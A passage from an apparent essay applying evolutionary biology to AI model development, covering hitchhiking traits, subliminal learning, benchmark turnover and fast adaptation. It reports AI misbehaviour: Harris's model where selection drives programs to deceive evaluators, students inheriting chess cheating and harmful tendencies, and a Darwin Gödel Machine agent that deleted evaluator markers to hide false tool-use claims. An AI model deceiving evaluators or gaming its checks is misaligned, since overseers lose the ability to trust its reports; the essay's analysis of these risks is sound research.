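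The comparison is too weak to support this conclusion. Data on individual mutations existed for only two of the eight biological cases, so Spiro generated artificial samples for the others from published summaries. Which case AI most resembles also depends on the measure. The fruit fly is the closest match in shape, but only 52% of its mutations are harmful, so it is among the most distant in proportions. A parameter that describes the harmful effects is 0.65 for AI, which is just above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, although Spiro places it within that range.

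The results also depended on how the experiments were collected. None of the component removals that Spiro gathered by hand improved performance, but 15.3% of the experiments that a language model extracted did. Spiro regards the second set as less biased, but neither set resembles a random sample of mutations, because researchers choose which components to remove and which results to publish, often to show that their own additions help.

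Spiro's interpretation of the 13% figure as the advantage of deliberate search is also hard to support. The figure mostly counts cases where a system improved after losing a part, and doesn't measure how often engineers' new ideas succeed. Spiro concedes that complex modular systems may show the same distribution whether or not they evolved. Ordinary software, for example, gives similar results when testers introduce faults.

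Spiro also cites as evidence 14 features, such as attention (a mechanism that lets a network weigh some inputs more than others), each of which different research groups invented three to five times. This could mean that few designs work well, but AI researchers also read each other's papers, and Spiro accepts that the counts are upper limits. The study supports the conclusion that most parts of a published architecture contribute something, so removing one usually does harm, but it doesn't show that AI architectures and organisms evolve by the same laws.

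### Harris's model of self-designing systems

Harris models systems in which the population itself produces new variants. Each AI program designs its successors, and the possible designs form an infinite tree with the starting program at its root. The tree runs one way because there are so many possible programs that a lineage will almost never return to an earlier design.

The model's main quantities are Q, the probability that a program designs a particular successor, and f, the program's fitness. Q depends on the program and the computer that runs it, while people set f by allocating computing resources. An amount y of the program produces Q × f × y of that successor in the next generation. For example, if a program has a fitness of 2 and designs successor A three-quarters of the time, each copy leaves 1.5 copies of A and 0.5 copies of other designs.

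Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, slightly less fit than itself, average fitness can fall to zero. People can give the lineage less computing power, but they cannot choose a better design because none exists. A capable system might design worse successors because a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards a better design, but nothing in the model ensures that the better design ever appears.

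A program's eventual success depends less on its own fitness than on its lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor of its lineage. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, so its lineage stays at three copies. Program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After four generations, B has about 3.4 descendants and A has 3, and B's lead keeps growing.

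A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. If growth in every lineage settles to a steady long-run average, a lineage whose exponent is below the root's will eventually become a negligible share of the population, however successful it looks at first.

Locked copies, which reproduce only themselves, prevent a lasting decline if they make up at least a fixed fraction η of every program's successors. Harris calls this condition "η-locking". To see why, suppose η is 0.1 and the highest fitness any chain of designs can reach is 2. The number of locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 then multiplies by more than 1.9 each generation.

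Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9 per generation. Unlocked programs above 1.9 turn at least a tenth of their successors into locked copies, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 outgrow both groups and take over. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so average fitness approaches 2. Nearly the whole population then consists of locked copies, and almost no new designs appear.

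This result covers only designs that the starting program's descendants can reach. A better design elsewhere has no effect, so the choice of starting program is a historical constraint. Harris's model does, however, make every reachable design available to selection. It treats the population as infinitely divisible, so a design with a one-in-a-billion chance of being produced still makes up a billionth of the successors and can later take over. In a finite population, that design might never arise, and arrival bias would matter.

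### Deception in Harris's model

The same theorem implies that programs could become highly deceptive if people reward deception by mistake. Harris supposes that fitness is the sum of two independently inherited parts, one from real capability and one from misleading the people who evaluate the program. If capability can add at most 5 to fitness and deception at most 1, a program reaches the highest possible fitness, 6, only when both parts are at their maximum. Under η-locking, the population's fitness approaches 6, so deception approaches its maximum too.

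Even a tiny reward for deception is enough, because the theorem describes the limit as time goes to infinity. In a small population or over a few generations, drift could easily outweigh such a reward. The theorem also assumes that deception doesn't otherwise reduce a program's fitness. If the effort of deceiving people made programs worse at their work, the fittest program might be honest.

Harris suggests allocating computing power to programs by their performance on a well-defined computational task instead of by human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing from deceiving a human evaluator. This seems sensible where such tasks exist, but it helps less with qualities such as good advice, which are hard to score without human judgement.

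High fitness does not guarantee usefulness, even without deception. Harris proves that expected usefulness approaches whatever level corresponds to the highest fitness if η-locking holds, fitness has an upper limit, and usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit. If one bad program could cause unlimited harm, the result no longer holds, because a few unfit programs can keep appearing while average fitness improves.

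Harris presents this as a simplified first attempt. The programs do not communicate, form coalitions, respond to human behaviour or change their designs to suit their rivals. They also cannot merge code or reuse parts of earlier systems, although developers do both today. People keep control of computing resources throughout, though Harris claims only that this is true at present.

### Shared limits on AI systems

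AI systems face physical constraints. A model cannot run if it needs more memory than any available computer has. Reusing old architectures resembles historical constraint. Training resembles development because it turns a design and a set of data into behaviour. Two companies may write different code and still get similar models if both train on much of the same text.

Spiro describes a companion study that provides some evidence of such similarity. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had a correlation of 0.77. The models also tended to misjudge the same topics that human forecasters had misjudged before ChatGPT existed. Spiro attributes this to biases in human writing that all the models learned. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but part of the correlation would arise without it, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong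 at once.

These limits are mostly weaker than biological ones because people can deliberately change them. Rewording one sentence of a prompt raised the average number of program skeletons from 1.7 to 140, and a developer who suspects that an architecture is limiting a model can try another. Apart from the physical limits, the limits AI systems share are therefore closer to arrival bias than to strict constraint.

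Arrival bias should matter most for frontier models, because each is expensive and developers compare few finished candidates. Suppose that standard training produces a flattering model ten times as often as a frank one, and that frank models have twice the advantage with customers. If finished models appeared one at a time, flattering models would still win five times as often. Arrival bias matters less in an automated search that compares thousands of programs at once, but the search can only choose among programs that its language model writes.

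If every available model has the same flaw, customers cannot select against it by choosing a different model. Similarly, if training rarely produces the selfish traits that Hendrycks fears, those traits may spread slowly even where competition would reward them.

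## Linked traits and transfer between lineages

Even when AI models differ in a trait that customers care about, customers have to choose between whole models, so the trait can spread or disappear because of the other traits that come with it. Biologists call traits linked when offspring usually inherit them together.

### Hitchhiking

Suppose a trait reduces fitness by 2% but appears in a lineage whose other traits raise fitness by 10%. The lineage's members leave 1.10 × 0.98, or about 1.08, copies for every copy that others leave. If the lineage starts at 1% of the population, it reaches 99% in about 122 generations, and the harmful trait spreads with it. The trait's covariance with fitness in the Price equation is positive the whole time, although every carrier would be fitter without it.

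John Maynard Smith and John Haigh named this effect hitchhiking in 1974. Its strength depends on recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different parents, which can separate a hitchhiker from the variant that carries it. Suppose a variant with a 10% advantage starts as one copy in a million, next to a rare neutral variant. The favoured variant takes about 145 generations to reach half the population. If recombination separates the two in 0.1% of copies each generation, 86% of the favoured copies still carry the neutral variant by then. At 5%, fewer than one in a thousand do.

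*How does adaptation sweep through the genome?* points out that the entire genome is linked in microbes that never exchange genes, as in many laboratory experiments. A mutation that becomes common in these experiments may therefore not have helped. To find out which mutations could have helped yeast, Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) deleted or added copies of almost every gene, one change at a time, and made the resulting strains compete under three nutrient shortages (*High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*). Most of the changes were neutral or harmful, and about 500 increased fitness.

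Hitchhiking can persist despite some recombination. *Determinants of selection in yeast evolved by genome shuffling* tracked 105 variants after two yeast strains had mixed their genomes. The variants formed nine groups whose members rose and fell in frequency together, and only three variants changed independently. This suggests that a few helpful mutations carried many of the others along.

### Interference between helpful variants

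Linkage also makes helpful variants compete with each other. Suppose one lineage gains a 5% advantage from a new mutation while another gains 6% from a different one. Without recombination, no offspring can inherit both. The second lineage displaces the first and the population loses a useful mutation, an effect biologists call clonal interference.

It is one case of a broader effect that William Hill and Alan Robertson described in 1966. Selection on one variant makes selection on linked variants less effective. For example, a helpful mutation can disappear because it arose in a genome full of harmful ones, and a harmful mutation can survive because it arose in a good genome.

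Interference is strongest where helpful mutations are common, usually in large populations. *Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* explains that when such mutations arise too often, only a fraction of them can reach fixation. In the bacteria studied, genomes picked up further helpful mutations while they were still spreading, so successive takeovers overlapped.

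*Adaptation to High Ethanol Reveals Complex Evolutionary Pathways* measured how often mutations declined in yeast grown in six separate reactors with high levels of alcohol. Each population was sequenced repeatedly, revealing 1,637 mutations in total. By the last samples, 117 of these had vanished, and 101 had fallen by more than 10% from their highest frequency. Drift could explain some of the disappearances, but it poorly explains the decline of a common mutation in a large culture. The paper attributes these declines to clonal interference.

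### Genetic draft

Around 2000, John Gillespie argued that hitchhiking can limit selection even in a very large population. In a population without recombination, each time a strongly favoured mutation takes over, every survivor descends from the one member in which it arose. A neutral variant with frequency p reaches fixation if that member carried it, which has probability p, and disappears otherwise. Gillespie called this process genetic draft. It resembles random drift, but the randomness comes from which genome the favoured mutation arises in.

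If such takeovers happen at a rate ρ per generation, a population of N members loses diversity at a rate of about 1/N + ρ. Its effective population size is then roughly

Ne = 1 / (1/N + ρ)

With one takeover every 1,000 generations, Ne is 500 for a population of 1,000 and 999 for a population of a million. It stays below 1,000 however large the population grows.

This matters for traits with small advantages. In 1,000 generations, an advantage of 0.01% raises a trait's frequency from 50% to about 52.5%. The next takeover then has a 52.5% chance of fixing the trait and a 47.5% chance of eliminating it. Drift alone would almost never eliminate such a trait in a population of a billion.

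The exact ceiling depends on takeovers happening independently. *Population genetic processes affecting the mode of selective sweeps* simulated influenza with 1.3 adaptive changes a year. The simple theory predicted at most 2.83 neutral differences between a typical pair of sequences, but the simulated viruses had far more, and diversity kept rising with population size. One likely reason is that several helpful mutations often reached fixation together, so takeovers came in clusters, with longer gaps in which diversity could recover.

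### What separates the traits of AI models

Customers choose an AI model as a whole, so its traits spread together, like genes in a genome without recombination. If a model is 10% more attractive because it programs well and 2% less attractive because it flatters its users, flattery will spread. Honesty could spread in the same way. Clonal interference can also happen. If one developer's model is unusually good at admitting uncertainty and a rival's is much better at programming, customers may abandon the first model before anyone combines the two traits.

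Draft may also matter for frontier models. Whenever a breakthrough lets one lineage displace most others, its minor habits become standard.

Developers have several substitutes for recombination. The simplest kind of model merging averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base model. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes that fine-tuning made to each, the merged model has the weights

base + ½(d₁ + d₂)

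An organism with two parents inherits some of each parent's genes intact and others not at all, so recombination can separate a good gene from a bad one. Averaging two models' weights instead keeps half of every change, wanted or not. Developers can emphasize some changes over others, but they rarely know which weights produce which trait. Merging also works poorly between models that were trained separately from scratch, because their weights do not correspond.

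Traits are easier to separate in modular agents. A company can replace an agent's search tool, memory or instructions without changing its language model, so a bad tool need not spread with a good model. However, the traits within the language model stay linked.

Further training can change those traits, but it often changes others as well. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful responses from one of 12 narrow categories, each pairing a subject (medicine, finance or sport) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). The models also gave harmful responses in other categories, especially when the task was the same. For example, a model trained to give harmful tutoring in one subject also did so in others.

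Askin and colleagues then retrained the damaged models on good responses. Examples from almost any one category brought harmful responses close to zero on a test of 240 prompts covering 29 subjects, so harmful behaviour in these models was closely linked across subjects and tasks. A developer who knows about a problem can therefore fix it broadly with a narrow correction, but one who trains a model for a narrow purpose and checks only that purpose may miss harm elsewhere.

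### Gene flow and swamping

Traits can also enter a lineage from outside. In the simplest model of gene flow, an island population receives migrants from a mainland where nobody has a certain variant. On the island, carriers of the variant leave 1 + s copies for every copy that others leave, but in each generation migrants replace a fraction m of the population. While the variant is rare, its frequency changes each generation by a factor of (1 − m)(1 + s). It persists only if this is above 1, which requires m to be less than about s. Its frequency then settles at

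p = 1 − m(1 + s)/s

If a variant gives islanders a 5% advantage, 79% of them have it when migration is 1%, and 37% have it when migration is 3%. In what biologists call swamping, the variant disappears at 5% migration even though it is still better suited to the island.

Water snakes on the islands of Lake Erie are a well-measured case of partial swamping. Most mainland snakes have dark bands, but plain snakes survive better on the islands' pale limestone shores, probably because predators have trouble seeing them. In the 1990s, Richard King and Robin Lawson estimated that banded snakes were 10% to 22% less fit there, and that about 13 mainland snakes joined an island population of roughly 1,300 each generation. This migration rate of about 1% is too low to eliminate the plain snakes, but it keeps reintroducing banded ones.

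Complete swamping is harder to document because the local variant is gone. Blue tits in southern France seem to come close. Those in patches of evergreen oak lay their eggs at a time that suits the surrounding deciduous woods but is too early for the caterpillars in their own trees. This is probably because birds keep arriving from the deciduous woods.

AI developers import traits by adopting each other's published methods, by training on text that other models wrote, and by distillation. Published methods are the easiest to adopt selectively, since a developer can use a rival's training technique without its data. Distillation is less selective. According to Dziennik.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja ma własne upodobania?*, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a researcher at the Warsaw University of Technology, said distillation is becoming common because it is faster and more effective than training a model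 from scratch.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that distillation can transfer traits that do not appear in the training data. They called this subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told GPT-4.1 (the teacher) that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 (the student) on it without mentioning owls.

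A student model trained on number lists from a teacher model that favoured owls named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. Students trained on number lists from a teacher with harmful tendencies encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Traits transferred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model.

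According to Sztyber-Betley, a student that starts out similar to its teacher moves closer to it when trained on anything the teacher produces. But some of the numbers may have meaning that people miss. The owl-loving model often produced 121, the snowy owl's plate number in *The Birds of America*, a famous book of illustrations.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and a student trained to imitate the resulting numbers learns the same shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. For four of the 16 animals they tested, adding the direction to an untrained model had no effect on its preferences, and those four preferences did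 not pass to students either. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why preferences transfer only weakly between them.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) question how robust the effect is. They studied LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adding a small set of new weights to a model and leaving the original ones fixed. Transfer was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and disappeared when they retrained all the original weights. It also depended on the wording of the instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none.

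*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) answers the first of these objections. With a suitable learning rate and enough data (up to a million examples), the trait transferred at every LoRA rank and when all the weights were retrained. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong, but their evidence that the effect is fragile still holds. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* also calls the effect brittle and notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will transfer.

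Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) is the most thorough test of whether teacher and student must share a base model. They used small language models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately, and compared each student with controls that learned from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in preference in those runs |
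|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models did occur, but it was much smaller. The strongest cases often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general use of language. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

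Conditional behaviors, cheating and useful skills can transfer as well as simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used teachers and students with the same base model. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Training a student on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, still below the teacher's 95.2%.

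Linked traits can also transfer together. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found clusters of related traits, so a student model sometimes acquired a preference similar but not identical to its teacher's.

Filtering the training text may not prevent this transfer. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. Harmful tendencies still transferred, and more strongly than when the student trained on the teacher's own text. The choice of text affected how much transferred, but the teacher determined the kinds of task in which the harmful behaviour appeared.

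For now, subliminal learning probably matters most among open-weight models, many of which share a base model, and within a single company that trains new models on the output of older ones. Between rival companies, far more is likely to transfer through the ordinary content of the text. Neither process quite fits the island model, in which migrants replace some residents and leave the rest unchanged. Training on outside text can shift every new model slightly in the same direction, so its effect belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

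### Does sharing weaken selection?

Boudry and Friederich think transfer between lineages is a reason to doubt Hendrycks's argument. In textbook cases of natural selection, traits pass from parents to offspring, and lineages branch like a tree. But AI developers borrow from rivals and from older models that are not direct ancestors. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lineages become tangled.

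Copying improvements between lineages weakens selection between whole lineages. If two equally common lineages compete and one discovers an improvement that gives it a 10% reproductive advantage per generation, it will grow from 50% to only about 55% of the population in two generations. If the other lineage then copies the improvement, the advantage disappears. Fast copying therefore makes it harder for one lineage of AI systems to displace the rest.

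But the improvement itself has reached the entire population in two generations. Without copying, only 55% would have it. Bacteria show the same effect when antibiotic resistance passes from one species to another, and few populations adapt faster than bacteria. Boudry and Friederich mention that such transfer is common among bacteria, but the bacterial example counts against any general claim that transfer weakens selection.

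An experiment published by the biologist Tim Cooper in 2007 shows one reason why transfer can help. He gave *E. coli* bacteria a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that lets them exchange genes, and compared them with bacteria that could not exchange genes. Gene exchange sped up adaptation about three times as much when the mutation rate was high as when it was low. This fits the idea that exchange reduces clonal interference, because helpful mutations compete more when there are more of them. Exchange also lets selection act on a trait in many different genomes, so the trait's success depends less on the genome it first appeared in.

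Sharing therefore weakens selection among lineages but can strengthen selection among traits. How this affects Hendrycks's argument depends on which traits get copied. Developers copy rivals' methods on purpose, mostly to gain capabilities they can measure, so a selfish trait would spread this way only if developers wanted it or it came with something else they wanted. A safety technique can spread just as quickly if developers want it.

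Accidental transfer can spread traits that no developer wants. Suppose a trait reduces fitness by a fraction c, and each carrier passes it to b members of other lineages per generation. While the trait is rare, it spreads if (1 − c)(1 + b) is above 1. A trait that reduces fitness by 2% therefore spreads if b exceeds about 0.0204, or roughly one transfer for every 49 carriers. Some plasmids persist in bacteria this way despite slowing their hosts' growth. A quirk of a popular teacher model could spread the same way, even if every student that picked it up attracted slightly fewer users.

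## Environments that change faster than selection acts

A trait has to stay advantageous for long enough to spread. If carriers leave 1 + s copies for every copy that others leave, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. Going from one in 1,000 to half the population therefore takes

t = ln(999) / ln(1 + s)

generations. That is about 17 generations for a 50% advantage, 140 for a 5% advantage and 700 for a 1% advantage.

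Suppose the environment favours carriers of a trait by 5% for 20 generations and then favours non-carriers by 5% for the next 20. A trait that starts at 50% of the population rises to 73% and falls back to 50%. Selection was equally strong in all 40 generations, but the net change is zero. A trait that starts at 0.1% reaches only 0.26% before the reversal.

### Geometric-mean fitness

When conditions vary over time, a lineage's long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of its fitness, which is the nth root of the product of its fitnesses over n generations. Harris's lineage exponent is a mean of this kind. If fitness alternates between 1.3 and 0.7, its ordinary average is 1.0. But the lineage's size changes by a factor of 1.3 × 0.7, or 0.91, every two generations, so it shrinks by an average of about 4.6% per generation. After 20 generations, the lineage is at 39% of its original size.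 A rival with a constant fitness of 0.98 has a lower ordinary average but is still at 67% of its original size.

This applies when good and bad generations affect the whole lineage at once. If instead half the members had a fitness of 1.3 and the other half 0.7 in every generation, the lineage would stay the same size.

Some desert plants leave part of their seed dormant, so a single dry year doesn't kill all of it. Biologists call this bet hedging. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, a seed that germinates leaves three seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and dormant seeds survive. A lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first dry year. If only a quarter germinate, the lineage multiplies by 1.5 in wet years and 0.75 in dry ones, and grows by about 6% a year in the long run. During a run of wet years, however, the plants whose seeds all germinate would spread fastest.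 Strong selection can therefore favour a trait for several generations even though it later destroys the lineage.

### Darwin's finches

In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, Grant and Grant report how medium ground finches and cactus finches changed on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major between 1972 and 2001. They measured both species every year and recorded which marked birds survived. In the medium ground finch, genetic differences accounted for 50% to 90% of the variation in body and beak measurements, so these traits could respond quickly to selection.

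Selection acted on body size about once every three years in both species, mainly because droughts changed the food supply. In the medium ground finch, selection favoured large birds as often as small ones, and the average size fell, rose sharply and then fell again more slowly.

Grant and Grant detected a significant evolutionary response eight times in the medium ground finch and seven times in the cactus finch. The finches' evolution was predictable over one generation. For beaks, the responses Grant and Grant predicted from selection and heritability correlated at 0.83 with those they observed. But the state of either species after 30 years was not predictable, because it depended on the weather.

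The reversals did not return the birds to their original size and shape. The medium ground finch's beak became more pointed in the mid-1980s and stayed that way for the next 15 years. The cactus finch became smaller even though selection repeatedly favoured large bodies. Interbreeding with the smaller medium ground finch was probably part of the reason, so gene flow may have outweighed selection. A study that ended after ten years would have found a change only in the medium ground finch's beak size.

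### The paradox of stasis

In many wild populations, selection seems to favour a heritable trait for decades, yet the trait hardly changes. Biologists call this the paradox of stasis. Body size is the usual example. Larger animals tend to survive and reproduce better, and *Bigger Is Fitter?* cites an average heritability of 0.33 across 151 estimates of body mass. Animals should therefore be getting larger quickly, but they mostly are not.

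Besides reversals like those in the medium ground finch, another possible explanation is that researchers have misidentified what selection favours. *A new explanation for unexpected evolution in body size* (Kruuk, 2017) discusses snow voles in the Swiss Alps, where heavier animals survive better. The age at which researchers weighed the young voles created part of this pattern. Genes for a larger body also lengthen development, and voles that are still developing when the first snow falls are at risk. These genes were becoming rarer, but the voles did not get lighter, presumably because changes in their surroundings offset the genetic decline.

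A hidden harm could also cancel a trait's advantage. Heavy red deer calves do better than light ones, but producing them might harm their mothers. Gauzere, Pemberton and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Maternal effects do not resolve the paradox of stasis in birth weight*, using one of the longest studies of a wild mammal. As the title indicates, it did not explain why birth weight stays the same.

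The best evidence for gene flow comes from great tits on the Dutch island of Vlieland. In *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change*, Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2026) analysed how many eggs females laid there between 1980 and 2023. They expected about 11% of each year's selection on this trait to appear as genetic change the following year, but only 3% did. When they left out newly arrived immigrants, the figure rose to 8%. Immigration would explain more than half of the shortfall, but the estimates are so uncertain that the shortfall itself could be due to chance.

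An experiment on the island supports this explanation. From 1996 to 2003, researchers removed the eggs of females with large clutches in the west and those with small clutches in the east, which reversed a genetic difference between the two areas. The new difference disappeared within eight years, although natural selection on clutch size was too weak to detect in that period. Evans and colleagues attribute much of this change to immigrants. Selection also varied no more from year to year than chance would produce, so a changing environment does not seem to explain stasis in these birds.

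Over much longer periods, a changing environment is a more plausible explanation. According to *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, vertebrate body size can change rapidly for a handful of generations and then slowly for more than a million years. This could happen if the best size moves back and forth within a narrow range. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* considers the possibility that populations follow a moving optimum without ever reaching it, but argues that this would require very weak selection towards the optimum. No single explanation seems to cover every case.

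### Turnover of AI models and benchmarks

Whether selection has time to act on AI models depends on how many generations pass before the criteria for success change. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some successive leaders differed by less than the index's margin of error.

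The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so successive leaders were better at roughly the same things. A new leader therefore does not mean that the criteria have changed. The turnover is more useful for estimating how long a generation lasts.

Individual benchmarks have lasted for several such generations. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench software problems, in August 2024. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on its problems or solutions. OpenAI also audited problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct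 answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months later, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

At seven weeks per generation, SWE-bench Verified lasted about 11 generations, and the recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted fewer than three. In 11 generations, a trait with a 5% advantage would spread from 0.1% of the population to only 0.17%. It would need an advantage of about 87% to reach half the population in that time. A trait that starts in one of five equally common lineages would need an advantage of only about 13% to reach half. These figures are rough because the leading models come from several developers, who also release models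 that never lead.

Once nobody looks at SWE-bench Verified scores, knowing the answers is of little use, but general programming skill still helps on the next test. Frequent benchmark changes therefore mainly oppose selection for traits that exploit one particular test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, revised its index in September 2026 and included data it keeps private, partly to make the index harder to game.

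Such changes offer much less protection against the traits that worry Hendrycks. A system that is awkward to switch off may have an advantage whichever benchmark is popular. Changing tests also does nothing within a single run of automated search, because the evaluator usually stays the same.

### Adaptation after an environmental change

Populations can also adapt by learning and deliberate search, which may keep up with changes that are too fast for selection. Lo and Zhao compare these mechanisms in their two-action model. A lineage in the model grows fastest when the fraction f of its members that take action A equals the probability p that the environment rewards A. Any other f reduces the lineage's expected log growth by an amount R, which they call "growth regret".

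At time zero, p changes permanently from p_old to p_new. A share q₀ of the population already has f = p_new, and the rest still have f = p_old. The population's regret depends only on its members' average f. Adaptation time is the number of generations until regret falls to a chosen fraction of its initial value, such as 1%.

Under Darwinian adaptation, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population improves only as the adapted lineage displaces the other. The adapted lineage's advantage in expected log growth per generation, Δ, equals the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment.

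If p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, Δ is 0.081, an advantage of about 8% per generation. When the adapted lineage starts very rare, the expected adaptation time grows in proportion to ln(1/q₀)/Δ. Making the lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. Because it can start arbitrarily rare, adaptation time has no upper limit. If q₀ is zero, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

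In Lamarckian adaptation, parents also pass what they learn to their offspring. In each generation, the maladapted lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap between its f and p_new. If λ is 10%, about a tenth of the gap is left after 22 generations. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so by then it has fallen to about 1% of its initial value. This works even if no member had the right behaviour at the start.

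Agent-directed adaptation adds a search before the learning step. The maladapted lineage generates n variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap to p_new, up to ρ. An external evaluator picks the variant closest to p_new, and learning then closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap.

Lo and Zhao simulated a change from 0.4 to 0.6 with q₀ = 0.0001, λ = 10% and ρ = 50%. The table gives the average number of generations each mechanism needed.

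| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Increasing the number of variants from one to ten saves only a few generations, because even the best variant can close at most half of the gap. If producing variants uses resources, an agent that minimizes the resources it uses to adapt generates fewer variants on harder problems, where each one achieves less.

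The ranking depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, learning and search always move behaviour towards the new optimum, and the evaluator always recognises the best variant, but in real automated searches most edits achieve nothing. The model also omits mutation, which slows selection because a rare lineage must first grow.

Lo and Zhao's proof that learning beats selection also requires a sufficiently strict target for regret and a λ above 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 7.8% in this example. With slower learning, selection eventually reduces regret at a faster rate, but this may not matter for a very long time. If λ were 5%, learning alone would still cut regret to 1% in about 45 generations, while selection would need 145.

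The environment in the model changes only once. If it changed every 50 generations, a lineage that began at one in 10,000 would typically grow to only about 0.6% before its advantage disappeared. A population that learned at 10% per generation would have closed more than 99% of the gap by then.

### Fast search for the wrong target

Fast adaptation is harmful if the evaluator has the wrong target. Suppose the true optimum is 0.6, but the evaluator picks the variants closest to 0.5, and learning also moves behaviour towards 0.5. With one variant per generation, the regret the evaluator measures falls to 1% in about six generations, but true regret stops falling once the agents settle at 0.5.

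Selection still favours the lineage that has kept the right behaviour, but its advantage over the misdirected agents is only about 2% per generation. If that lineage starts at one in 10,000, it needs roughly 450 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator's target is 0.55, the error is smaller and does less damage in each generation, but it lasts longer because the advantage is only about 0.5% and the same growth takes roughly 1,800 generations.

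Lo and Zhao describe a flawed evaluator from the Darwin Gödel Machine. One agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had used tools. It achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect such claims.

In the model, selection eventually corrects the evaluator's mistake because the behaviour that leaves the most descendants is also what the developers intended. Developers of real AI systems cannot count on this. If selfish systems gain more users or computing power, as Hendrycks expects, selection would reinforce an evaluator's mistake that favours them.

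## Organisation that suppresses competition among parts

A changing environment keeps redirecting selection, but the organisation of a larger unit can stop selection among its members more permanently. An animal's cells meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, since they mutate, pass their mutations to daughter cells and divide at different rates. Yet in most animals the fastest-dividing cells do not take over.

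Biologists call the events that created such units major evolutionary transitions. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey gives the standard examples. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, single cells formed multicellular organisms, and some animals formed societies like those of ants. Each time, parts that had reproduced independently came to depend on the reproduction of the whole. In the Price equation for whole units, competition among the parts appears as a bias in transmission, as it did with the yeast mitochondria. When organisation removes this bias, selection among the units determines the outcome.

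### Single-cell starts, germlines and fair meiosis

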